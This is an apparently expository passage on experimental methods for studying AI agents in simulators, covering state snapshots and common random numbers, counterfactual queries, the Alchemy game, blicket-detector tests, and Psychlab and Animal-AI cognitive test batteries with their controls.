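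The state of a physics engine includes less obvious parts. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a documentation page for an engine common in robotics research, lists positions, velocities, the internal state of motors, the clock, and stored readings for delayed sensors. It also lists the accelerations from the previous step, which the engine uses as a first guess when it calculates contact forces. A different first guess has a negligible effect on one step, but in many systems such differences grow exponentially, so two runs that start with different guesses soon diverge.

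MuJoCo keeps masses in a structure separate from this saved state. If an experimenter doubles a block's mass in one branch and then restores only the state, the block stays heavy. The engine also never clears applied forces, so a force meant as a single push continues until the experimenter sets it to zero.

Some simulators can't restore a state exactly. Genesis World, a robot simulator, uses 32-bit numbers by default, so a reloaded state matches the saved one only to about that precision. It also doesn't check whether a saved state fits the scene, and a mismatch can cause corruption without warning. Rounding errors usually matter little over a short run, but some systems are very sensitive to small changes. In Interphyre's catapult puzzle, a falling ball flings another ball toward a target. In some regions, changing the drop height by 0.01 units in a world 10 units high can send the flung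 ball somewhere completely different.

### Why an equal seed is not enough

Restoring the random-number generator gives both branches the same sequence of numbers, but the branches may use those numbers for different purposes. Imagine a maze game with three enemies. At each step, every enemy takes the next number in the sequence and turns left if it is below 0.5. The experimenter removes enemy 1 from one branch:

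| Next number | Unchanged branch | Branch without enemy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | enemy 1 turns left | enemy 2 turns left |
| 0.82 | enemy 2 turns right | enemy 3 turns right |
| 0.47 | enemy 3 turns left | enemy 2 turns left at the next step |

Enemies 2 and 3 immediately turn the other way, although nothing about them has changed. If the agent then behaves differently, the experimenter can't tell whether it is responding to the missing enemy or to the new paths of the others.

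Most epidemic simulations draw all their random numbers from one central generator, according to Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. One person's vaccination then changes which random numbers everyone else receives, so a vaccine that can only help may appear to increase disease in some pairs of runs.

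Their remedy is a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected or how long an illness lasts. The program derives each stream's starting point from the shared seed and the decision's name. At every time step, it returns the stream to its start and jumps forward by the number of steps so far, so earlier draws can't shift it. Each person also has a fixed place in the list of numbers. The result amounts to a lookup:

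```
random number = f(seed, kind of decision, time step, individual)
```

In the maze game, enemy 2 would always take the second number in the list for that step, whether or not enemy 1 was there. For an event that involves two individuals, such as an infection, Klein and colleagues calculate one number from the two individuals' own numbers, so removing a third individual doesn't change that number.

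Individuals who first appear during the run are harder to match. *Common Random Numbers*, a documentation page for the simulation framework Vivarium, gives the example of John Smith, the 500th person in a simulated population. If the experimenter doubles the birth rate, the 500th person is someone else. Vivarium therefore identifies people by characteristics such as age, sex and the time they entered the simulation. Klein and colleagues derive a newborn's place in the list from a parent's place, which leaves a small chance that two newborns share a place and receive the same numbers. A game that creates new enemies during play would need a similar rule.

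### How much shared randomness saves

Sharing random numbers doesn't change the average difference between two conditions, but it can make the estimate of that difference much more precise. If X and Y are the scores in the two conditions, then:

```
Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)
```

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both conditions, so each variance is 100. If the runs are independent, the covariance is zero and the difference has a variance of 200. If shared random numbers give the scores a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 90, and the variance of the difference falls to 100 + 100 − 180 = 20. Getting a standard error of 1 point on the average difference then takes 20 pairs of runs instead of 200.

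Klein and colleagues measured such reductions in a simulated program to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. They compared their separate streams with a central generator that started from the same seed in both conditions. When the program reached 10 percent of women, the separate streams cut the number of runs needed for a given precision about 38-fold. When it reached 90 percent, the reduction was only 3-fold, because the larger change made the paired runs less alike.

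The saving also shrinks as the simulated period gets longer. In a simulation of HIV prevention, it was 24-fold for infections averted after 5 years, 2.3-fold after 20 and 1.4-fold after 50, by which time the effects had reached most of the population. The same pattern is likely with agents, because once an agent responds to a change, its new actions alter what it observes next. Shared random numbers therefore probably help more when comparing an agent's next few moves than when comparing final scores.

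Shared random numbers can make an estimate worse. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* describes an inventory model in which sharing them produced a negative correlation between the two conditions. In the example above, a correlation of −0.5 would raise the variance to 300. This can happen when the same random event helps in one branch and hurts in the other, such as when an enemy turns left but the agent has gone left in only one branch. According to *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, researchers had proved a benefit only for a rather limited class of systems. An experimenter can first check whether the scores in a few pairs rise and fall together.

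### What would have happened in this run?

"How often would the agent lose the point if the opponent were frozen?" is an interventional question about runs in general. Shared random numbers aren't required to answer it, but they reduce the compute needed. A counterfactual question is about one particular run, such as "The agent lost this point, so would it have lost it if the opponent had been frozen?" The luck in that run is part of the question, so the experimenter has to keep it fixed.

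Two programs can agree on every interventional question and disagree on a counterfactual one. Suppose an agent opens door A or door B, and the program flips a fair coin to decide whether it wins:

```
Program 1:  heads wins and tails loses, whichever door the agent opens
Program 2:  door A wins on heads, door B wins on tails
```

In both programs, each door wins half the time. Suppose the agent opened door A and won, so the coin came up heads. Door B would also have won in Program 1, but it would have lost in Program 2. Separate runs can't distinguish the programs even if the experimenter chooses the door, because each run shows the result for only one door for a given flip.

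An experimenter with a snapshot from just before the flip can restore it and choose door B to see what would have happened. The result depends on how the programmer connected the coin to the doors. In a third program with a separate coin for each door, door B would have won with probability one half. Reorganizing a simulator's random streams can therefore change the answer to a counterfactual question without changing any probabilities.

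With no simulator to restore, an analyst may know only the probabilities. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) give an example with four possible outcomes and two actions:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the first action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the second action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
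| Second divided by first | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

A program could generate these outcomes by laying their probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and drawing a random point. Suppose the first action led to outcome 2. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same point gives outcome 3 after the second action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4.

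Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the second action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. The outcome can change from i to j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, outcome 2 can stay the same or become 4, but not 3.

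Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It draws a separate random number u_i between 0 and 1 for every outcome, converts it to a noise value g_i, and selects the outcome with the highest total:

```
g_i = −log(−log u_i)
outcome = the i with the largest value of log p_i + g_i
```

To answer the counterfactual question, the analyst finds noise values that would have produced the observed outcome, keeps them, and replaces the old probabilities p_i with the new ones. Many sets of noise values fit one observation, so the answer is usually a probability. In the example, the outcome would have had about a 77 percent chance of staying 2 and about a 23 percent chance of becoming 4. These figures depend on the Gumbel-max model, and no data could confirm them, because other models produce the same outcomes equally often.

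Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for errors in a treatment policy for simulated patients with sepsis. They generated 1,000 patient histories, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned a model of the disease from the remaining data. A policy trained on that model looked better than the original treatment by standard estimates but was worse. The counterfactual estimate of its average result was just as misleading.

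Individual cases were more useful. In 10 percent of the histories, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor reviewing the patient's full record could have found the error.

### One observation of an unknown agent

Déletang and colleagues also consider an analyst who can't rerun the agent, perhaps because it acts in the real world or its owner restricts access. In their gated-room test, two identical rooms each contain a red and a green reward, and one of the two gates opens at random. The analyst sees an unknown agent enter the open room once and take the red reward, and wants to know which reward it would have taken if the other gate had been open.

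An analyst with a simulator could go back, switch the gates and see which reward the agent took. Déletang and colleagues had no simulator, so they had to assume what kinds of agents exist. They trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green ones, then assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. After the one observation, the probability that it was the red type rose to 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken red in the other room was 0.992.

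The second figure follows from how reliably the two trained agents choose their own color. If each does so with probability 0.996, the calculation is:

```
0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992
```

An agent that prefers red in one room and green in the other would fit the observation just as well, but the model doesn't include this type. The high probability therefore comes mostly from considering only two types. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer is meaningful only when the analyst has a suitable group of agents for comparison, and that nobody can verify it by experiment.

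### Branching when two objects touch

An experimenter must choose when to branch. A fixed step number works badly if the same event happens earlier in one run than in another. Interphyre can instead take a snapshot when two objects touch, when they have touched for long enough, when an object crosses a line or reaches a certain speed, or when any condition the experimenter has programmed becomes true.

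In each puzzle, the player places a red ball, and the physics then runs without further choices or random events. Chandra and colleagues demonstrate branching on two versions of the catapult puzzle, which they call seeds 8 and 5. They started from placements known to solve each version. They took a snapshot when the red ball hit the catapult's arm, ran the simulation for another half second until the green ball was in the air, and then made one change:

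| Change | Seed 8 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | success | success |
| Remove the black ball | failure | success |
| Shrink the red ball | success | failure |

In seed 8, the green ball has to bounce off the black ball to reach its target, while in seed 5 it flies there directly. Averaging the two would suggest that each change causes failure half the time, which is true of neither seed. Two cases are too few to show how common such differences are.

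The effect of removing the black ball is easy to understand, but the effect of shrinking the red one is more puzzling. Chandra and colleagues attribute the failure to a different launch, even though by their own account the green ball was already in the air. A later collision might explain the failure, and the simulator's record of contacts could be checked for one. The catapult's sensitivity is another reason for caution. If a tiny push to the red ball also led to failure, the result would be better evidence of how delicate the throw was than of the effect of the ball's size.

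Chandra and colleagues' code outline creates a new simulator for each branch and replays the run up to the contact. Because the physics is deterministic, this gives the same state as restoring a snapshot. Replay takes longer but needs less storage, and it is reliable only if the experimenter controls every random input.

### Branching language-model agents

Language-model agents make that control difficult. If an agent works on a computer, the world state includes files, databases and running programs, and the agent's memory includes its conversation and any notes. Restoring a saved virtual machine can bring back the files and programs, but it can't unsend an email or return an outside website to its earlier state.

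The model also adds randomness, because it usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, weighted by probability. Even when it always takes the most probable token, the same input can lead to different outputs because servers process requests in groups of varying size. The group size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent writes afterward may change.

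Recording a run lets a simulator start alternative futures from the same past without generating that past again. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, defines an intervention by the step at which a branch begins and the operation to perform there. The branch reuses its parent's recorded data up to that step. After that, the agents face a new situation for which no recording exists.

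An experimenter who controls the model's token sampling could extend the pairing by saving the Gumbel noise for each position in the text and reusing it in the other branch. This would soon run into the same problem as equal seeds, because if one branch contains an extra sentence, the noise for the 200th token applies to different parts of the two texts.

The practical alternative is to run many branches with the change and many without it, all from the same snapshot. If the agent succeeds about half the time, 50 independent branches per condition give a standard error of 10 percentage points on the difference, and 200 give 5 points. The unchanged branches are necessary because the original run is only one sample of what the agent might have done. This method estimates the interventional effect of the change on the agent's chance of success from the saved moment. It can't determine whether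 the original run would have turned out differently. The effect may also depend on the moment, so a general result requires dividing the branches among many snapshots.

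## Hidden rules that the experimenter knows and the agent must discover

An experimenter who knows a simulator's hidden state can also leave it alone and use it to check how much an agent has worked out about the rules of its world. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a game that DeepMind researchers designed for this purpose. The game's rules change between episodes but always follow the same general pattern, so an agent can learn during training how to investigate new rules quickly. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

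### Stones, potions and a hidden cube

The player has three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Stones differ in size, color and shape, and a marker on each shows its value. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player collects a stone's points by dropping it into the cauldron.

The hidden rules, which Wang and colleagues call the chemistry, form a graph. Its eight nodes are the corners of a cube, one for each stone that can occur, and its edges are the changes that potions can make. Each corner has three coordinates c₁, c₂ and c₃, each equal to −1 or 1, which determine the stone's value:

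```
value = 15               if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 3
value = c₁ + c₂ + c₃     otherwise (−3, −1 or 1)
```

Each potion color moves stones in one direction along one axis of the cube. Some edges may be missing, so a potion that enlarges purple stones may do nothing to blue ones.

An episode has ten trials. The program draws a new chemistry for each episode and new stones and potions for each trial. The cube and the formula for values never change. Red and green potions always have opposite effects, as do yellow and orange, and pink and turquoise. There are 109 possible sets of edges, 48 ways to assign potion colors to directions and 32 ways to match corners to appearances, which gives 109 × 48 × 32 = 167,424 chemistries.

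In the 3D version, the agent sees a picture of the table and has to move around and handle the objects. In the symbolic version, it receives a list of features and chooses a stone and a potion, or a stone and the cauldron.

### Working out one chemistry

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave language models a text version of Alchemy and published parts of an episode played by Gemini 2.5. The episode's first trial began with three pointed stones: a small purple one worth −1, a small blue one worth 1 and a large purple one worth 1.

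A player who knows the fixed rules can find the most valuable stone before using any potion. In this version each edge changes one feature, so a stone worth 1 differs from the stone worth 15 in only one feature. Only two stones differ in one feature from both stones worth 1. One of them, the small purple pointed stone, is worth −1, so the other, the large blue pointed stone, must be worth 15.

The same player could have learned this from the potions Gemini used:

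| Potion | Result | Ways left to assign colors |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 48 |
| Pink on the small purple stone | no change | 48, or 24 if no edges are missing |
| Turquoise on the same stone | it becomes large | 8 |
| Red on a blue stone | it becomes purple | 2 |
| Orange on a pointed stone | it becomes round | 1 |

The player can also infer what pink does from the turquoise result, because the two colors have opposite effects. A player who knew only that the six colors act in six different directions would start with 720 possible assignments of colors to directions and still have 120 after the turquoise result.

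Gemini did not know the fixed rules in this run. After the first trial, it wrote that the highest value it had seen was 1 and listed the large blue pointed stone among the stones worth 1. By the fifth trial, it knew this stone was worth 15.

### The ideal observer

Because the generator is known, Wang and colleagues could compute an ideal observer, a reference player that draws the best possible inferences from what the agent could have seen. It starts with the true probability of every chemistry and eliminates those that contradict its observations:

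```
P(chemistry | history) ∝ P(chemistry)   if it fits the history
P(chemistry | history) = 0              if it does not
```

It then searches through the available actions. For each potion, it weights the possible results by their probability and adds up the points it could still earn after each one:

```
value(potion) = Σ P(result) × value of the best play after that result
```

It therefore experiments when the information is likely to pay off later in the trial. It doesn't plan beyond the current trial, because that would take too much computation, so a player that did could in principle score higher. Any such gain must be small, since even an oracle that knows the chemistry from the start scores only about four points more. These are the mean scores over 1,000 episodes:

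| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO agent, 3D version | 156.2 |
| V-MPO agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent, 3D version | 140.2 |

V-MPO and IMPALA are reinforcement learning methods that did well on other tasks. The random heuristic dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15, puts it in the cauldron and starts on another. It gets about half the ideal observer's score without learning anything about the chemistry. After a billion training episodes, the symbolic V-MPO agent had closed only 7 percent of the gap between the heuristic's score and the ideal observer's.

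This yardstick is available only for fairly simple worlds. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, a 2026 paper that also uses Alchemy, notes that the exact predictor is tractable only when the environment is deterministic.

### Locating the failure

The V-MPO agent scored no better in the symbolic version, so neither vision nor movement explains its low score. Wang and colleagues worked out which chemistries the agent's observations ruled out and found that its actions had effectively revealed the right one, so it didn't lack evidence either. The agent still used about as many potions in the last trial as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer.

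They then trained agents with extra inputs. In the symbolic version, an agent that received the full chemistry scored close to the ideal observer. An agent that received only the set of chemistries still possible did almost as well, and it used fewer potions as the episode went on. The agents could therefore act on the rules once they had them. In the 3D version, the same inputs helped much less unless the agent also received the symbolic description of the table. This suggests that the agent had trouble connecting the rules to what it saw.

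The most surprising improvement came from an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that the network learns to make during training. Wang and colleagues had the agent report how many stones had each feature and how many potions there were of each color. In the symbolic version, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's, even though the agent received no extra input and the counts were already visible in the observation. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less. The network could evidently learn the main task, but training on reward alone had not been enough.

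### One learned model, six scores

Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separated learning the rules from choosing actions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next observation and reward in symbolic Alchemy. Its training data came from one million episodes of random play, a thousandth of what V-MPO had used. To choose an action, a tree search used the trained network to simulate possible futures. Each expansion added one more simulated action to the tree:

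| Expansions per move | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 500 | 161.8 |
| 1,250 | 207.1 |
| 2,500 | 220.5 |
| 5,000 | 229.5 |
| 10,000 | 251.5 |

The best score is 76 percent of the way from the random heuristic's score to the ideal observer's. All six scores come from the same network, so they differ only because of planning. With 100 expansions, the agent scored far below the random heuristic even though it predicted the game just as well, so a low score is poor evidence that an agent doesn't know the rules.

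### Language models and the blicket detector

Developmental psychologists study causal learning with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) introduced a virtual version that both children and reinforcement learning agents can use.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used a similar machine with four objects to compare adults with language models. For the models, two of the objects were always causes. Either one was enough to switch on the machine, or it needed both. Players chose their own tests, then named the causes and the rule. These are the numbers of completely correct answers:

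| Player | Needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

When the machine needs both causes, testing objects one at a time never switches it on. With six possible pairs of causes and two rules, there are 12 possibilities. A single object would switch on the machine in three of them and a pair in six, so a pair is the better first test.

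Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally do worse than the top human players when both causes are needed. But they define top players as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 was correct more often than the average adult under both rules. In its successful runs under the harder rule, it also needed slightly fewer tests on average (10.4 compared with 11.2).

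### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Newer tests use more complicated rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games that reveal neither their rules nor how to win. Opus 5, the best model tested on the full set, won 50. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, so the games are winnable, but this doesn't show how well people usually do. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 with them, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules.

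That isn't true of every model. In the *Witness* puzzles of Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths are valid. Players score higher by solving levels in few actions compared with human testers. Opus 5 scored 63.6 when given general advice and 97.8 when given a description of the rules of the same length. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 9.1 to 10.1, so it had trouble even when it was given the rules.

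On the private Witness games, the best of 18 models solved 24 percent of the levels. This understates what the models can do, because a run ends at the first unsolved level and all later levels count as failures. When Opus 5 could also run code, its score over the first five levels rose from 30.6 to 68.1. Some of the gain came from programs that submitted several paths at once and let the game pick out a valid one. Without the levels solved this way, the score was 55.3.

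In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write their theory of a game as a program. Their system checks the program against everything the agent has observed, uses it to search for plans, and stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails. GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public DiG-bench games with this system and 19 without it. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, Claude Fable 5's score on a similar measure of efficiency rose from 58.7 to 99.2 percent.

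A program is also easier to compare with the true rules than an agent's behavior is. Zeng and colleagues check the program only against the agent's own history, but an experimenter with the game's code could run both the program and the game from states the agent never visited.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, an October 2026 benchmark of new games, the top human players scored higher than the best agents. Agents could learn the hidden rules but struggled to turn them into good strategies.

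### Good scores and wrong rules

Gemini's own Alchemy episode shows that a high score is not enough to conclude that an agent "understands the causal structure". By the middle of the fifth trial, Gemini had 30 points from two stones of the highest value. Yet it wrote in its summary of that trial that pink potions have no effect. This must be wrong, because turquoise potions turn small purple stones into large ones and pink potions always do the opposite. The mistake did not lower Gemini's score, because the most valuable stone was large and Gemini had no reason to shrink anything. An experimenter could expose the error by making a small stone the most valuable without changing the potions.

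Comparing an agent with the ideal observer is also a problem because the ideal observer starts with the designer's knowledge of which chemistries can occur. An agent can learn this over a billion training episodes, but a language model playing Alchemy for the first time can't. The model may sensibly test pink after turquoise, even though that wastes a potion by the ideal observer's standard. When Sawyer and colleagues told models about the potion pairs and the range of values, and that the game is deterministic, scores rose sharply for Claude 3.7, o4-mini and GPT-4o, and slightly for Gemini. Missing background knowledge therefore explained part of the models' shortfall.

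Sawyer and colleagues also replaced the chemistry without warning after ten trials. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered if they wrote a summary after every trial and knew the potion pairs and range of values. Without this help, the performance of both collapsed. GPT-4o had improved strongly before the change but afterward did no better than the random heuristic, even with the help.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the rule of a blicket detector partway through. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a written procedure for investigating and a monitor that suggested new hypotheses when the old ones failed. The procedure accounted for 94 percent of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor kept the agent from settling on the outdated rule. The designers had written the monitor's hypotheses in advance, including that the order of objects might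 matter or that the detector might be unreliable. In the versions where those hypotheses were true, the system gave no reliable benefit.

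## Tests for artificial agents borrowed from animal and human psychology

The blicket detector is one of many tests that AI researchers have taken from psychology. Psychologists can't observe an ability such as memory directly, so they infer it from how a subject behaves in several tasks. They also run control conditions, versions of a task that help rule out simpler explanations for success or failure.

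Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is the standard example of why controls matter. Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer or whom he couldn't see, Hans usually failed. He had learned to stop tapping when people made small, unintentional movements as he reached the right number.

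The arithmetic test lacked construct validity, meaning it didn't measure the ability it was supposed to measure. The simulators Psychlab and Animal-AI let researchers give agents versions of established psychological tests, along with the tests' controls.

### A laboratory with a simulated screen

*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) describes a testing room built at DeepMind inside a first-person 3D game world. The agent stands on a platform in front of a large screen and answers by looking at part of it. The experimenter writes a script that sets what appears on the screen, where, how large and for how long, and which areas the agent is rewarded for looking at.

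The released tasks include finding a target among other objects, noticing whether a set of objects changed during a delay, judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, tracking several identical circles, and recognizing pictures from earlier trials. Agents of this kind don't understand instructions, so they have to learn each task from rewards, as laboratory monkeys do.

In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, difficulty adapts to the player. Each new trial is equally likely to come from the current level, the next harder level, or any level up to the current one. The player moves up after getting at least 75 percent of the harder trials right, and down after getting less than half of the current level's trials right. The experiments produce a curve of accuracy against a physical quantity, such as symbol size. In that case, the curve shows the smallest symbol an agent can reliably identify,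 which is more useful than an average reward for deciding whether the agent can do a particular job.

### From an eye test to a change in the agent

Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, one of DeepMind's best agents at the time, with an eye test. The symbol is a ring with a gap, and the player has to report where the gap is. UNREAL received pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, so it was no surprise that a person with a 640 by 640 picture could identify smaller rings. But the person also did better with an 84 by 84 picture. The picture therefore contained information that UNREAL wasn't using, possibly because its network discards detail between one layer and the next. (The human results come from a single person, who was one of the paper's authors.)

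The researchers then tested whether size also affects learning. UNREAL learned to look at a letter E sooner when the letter was large. The researchers suggest that this happens because a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in a picture and adds up the learning signal from all of them, so a larger object changes the weights more. This explanation would apply to many agents.

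This can lead to a bad policy. In another version, choosing the object on the left earned a reward of 2 and choosing the one on the right earned 1. UNREAL tended to learn to choose the left object when both were the same size, but the right object when that one was larger.

The result suggested enlarging whatever the agent looks at directly. Leibo and colleagues rendered the scene at 168 by 168 pixels, then reduced it to 84 by 84 by dropping more rows and columns toward the edges than near the center. This roughly imitates the fovea, the part of the human eye with the sharpest vision, and required no change to the network. They predicted faster learning or better performance in laser tag games, where the agent usually centers its view on the objects that matter. UNREAL's scores rose in all eight games.

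The higher scores support the idea but don't isolate the effect of size, because the center of the new picture also contains finer detail. A useful control would enlarge the center of an ordinary 84 by 84 picture, which adds size without detail.

Visual search tests show that an agent can be as accurate as a person and still solve a task differently, so accuracy alone is not enough to compare them. When people look for an object with a unique color, the number of other objects hardly affects how long they take. When they look for a particular combination of color and orientation, each additional object adds time. The agent UNREAL and the person tested were both almost perfectly accurate at both tasks, but UNREAL's reaction time never depended on the number of objects.

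UNREAL performed no better than chance at judging motion, detecting changes and tracking circles. Leibo and colleagues see this as evidence that it had trouble combining information over time, despite having a memory layer. But they note that monkeys in a classic motion experiment learned the task in four stages, beginning with looking at a point. UNREAL had no such preparation, so its failure at judging motion may be due to the training rather than a missing ability.

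### An arena described in a text file

Animal-AI is a simulated enclosure for giving artificial agents tests from animal research. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025, *Behavior Research Methods*) describes a square arena 40 units wide. The agent is one unit wide and can move forward and backward and turn. The rewards are green and yellow spheres, which stand in for food. Touching a red zone ends the episode with a penalty, and the agent loses a little reward at every step, so it has a reason to hurry.

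A configuration file lists every object with its position, size, rotation and, for many objects, color. It can also schedule events, such as a period of darkness or a delay before the agent can move. Here is an invented example in simplified notation, with height as the middle coordinate:

```
Arena     lights out from step 20 to step 40
Agent     at (20, 0, 5), cannot move for the first 60 steps
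Reward    at (20, 0, 25), rolling left
Wall      at (10, 0, 20), 12 units wide, opaque
```

In one test, a reward rolls behind an opaque wall in the dark, and the agent has to find it. The control arena has a transparent wall instead, so the agent can see the reward, but the route to it is the same.

The arena built from the file may not match the design. If two objects overlap, the program puts one of them somewhere else, and an experimenter who doesn't notice will run a different test from the one intended. A separate design tool marks overlaps with a red border.

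### The 2019 competition and a comparison with children

The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 attracted more than 60 entries. Entrants had the arena and its objects for training, and they knew that the tests would be problems animals can solve, but they didn't see any of the tests. There were 300, each in three variants, in ten categories:

- finding food
- choosing between rewards
- getting around obstacles
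- avoiding danger
- reasoning about space
- coping with new colors and surfaces
- acting during blackouts
- remembering hidden objects
- comparing quantities
- using objects as tools

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tests. The children earned 61 percent of the available points on average, and the agents 34 percent. The two groups did about equally well at finding food and choosing between rewards. The children did better in every other category, though both groups did poorly with tools. The children had twice as much time per test, to allow for slower reactions, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. At least six children solved each test, so all 40 are solvable.

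Some agents failed in ways that suggested they relied on shortcuts. Their scores on a simple navigation test changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colors, although the colors were irrelevant to the task.

The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, had almost the same average on these 40 tests but very different strengths. At finding food, ironbar did better than 97 percent of the children and Trrrrr better than 46 percent. At not being confused by new colors and surfaces, ironbar did better than 1 percent and Trrrrr better than 18 percent. During training, Trrrrr's developers had rewarded it for moving upward, so it looked for ramps.

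For a 2025 paper, Voudouris and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on one of the three variants of each test, then evaluated them on all three. Dreamer-v3, which learns to predict how its environment will change, would have come 25th of 64 in the competition. PPO would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that moved at random. Trrrrr and ironbar also used versions of PPO, but with training programs their developers had designed for the purpose, so PPO's low rank reflects how it was trained more than what the algorithm can learn.

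### Separating memory from a reflex

Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022) introduced a large set of tests for it, based on experiments with infants and animals. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Voudouris, Liu and colleagues used 4,202 arenas from this set, of which 1,830 required object permanence.

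In the cup test, a reward drops behind one of three walls while the agent watches. The agent then climbs one of three ramps and can't come back, so it gets only one choice. In the control arenas, the walls are transparent or missing. In a similar test, the reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. The control arenas for that test have holes too shallow to hide the reward.

The researchers also wrote an agent that follows fixed rules and has no memory of objects it has seen. It approaches any reward in view, avoids red zones and goes around walls. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

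| Agent | Cups, reward visible | Cups, reward hidden | Holes, reward visible | Holes, reward hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Rule-following agent | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic and control arenas | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 |

The control arenas make the other results interpretable. In the cup test, the rule-following agent reached a visible reward 41.8 percent of the time. If it climbed ramps equally well when the reward was hidden, but had to guess which of the three to climb, it would succeed about 14 percent of the time (41.8 / 3). Its actual rate was 11.5 percent, close to the rate for guessing, as expected of an agent that approaches whatever is in view.

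Dreamer-v3 failed every cup test with a hidden reward, but it almost never reached a visible reward there either, so these failures aren't evidence about its memory. The hole tests are more informative, because the agent succeeded 70.4 percent of the time when it could see the reward and 5.7 percent when it couldn't. Guessing would succeed between 5.9 and 17.6 percent of the time, depending on the number of holes. The hole results still aren't conclusive, since the agent had trained on the shallow holes and never on the deep ones, and the new appearance may have caused the failures.

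Thirty children aged 4 to 7 passed 74 percent of their tests overall. In the cup test, they did no worse when the reward was hidden.

Passing the cup test would still not establish object permanence. An agent could go to the place where it last saw the reward and search from there, without representing the reward as something that still exists. The battery therefore includes another test, based on an experiment with newly hatched chicks. The reward rolls away from the center, and in some arenas the lights go out before it has reached either side. When they come back on, it is behind a wall. Different simple rules succeed in different tests:

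| Rule | Cups, reward hidden | Rolling reward with a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Approach a visible reward | guesses | guesses |
| Go to where the reward was last visible | succeeds | fails |
| Go behind the largest wall | guesses, because the walls are equal | often succeeds |
| Work out where the reward must be | succeeds | succeeds |

The rule-following agent had no memory of objects but still found the hidden reward in about 48 percent of the arenas based on the chick experiment, probably because there were few places to search. Voudouris and colleagues therefore counted an agent's results as strong evidence only if it beat both the random agents and the rule-following one. Only the children showed a convincing pattern across all the tests and controls.

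### Language models in the arena

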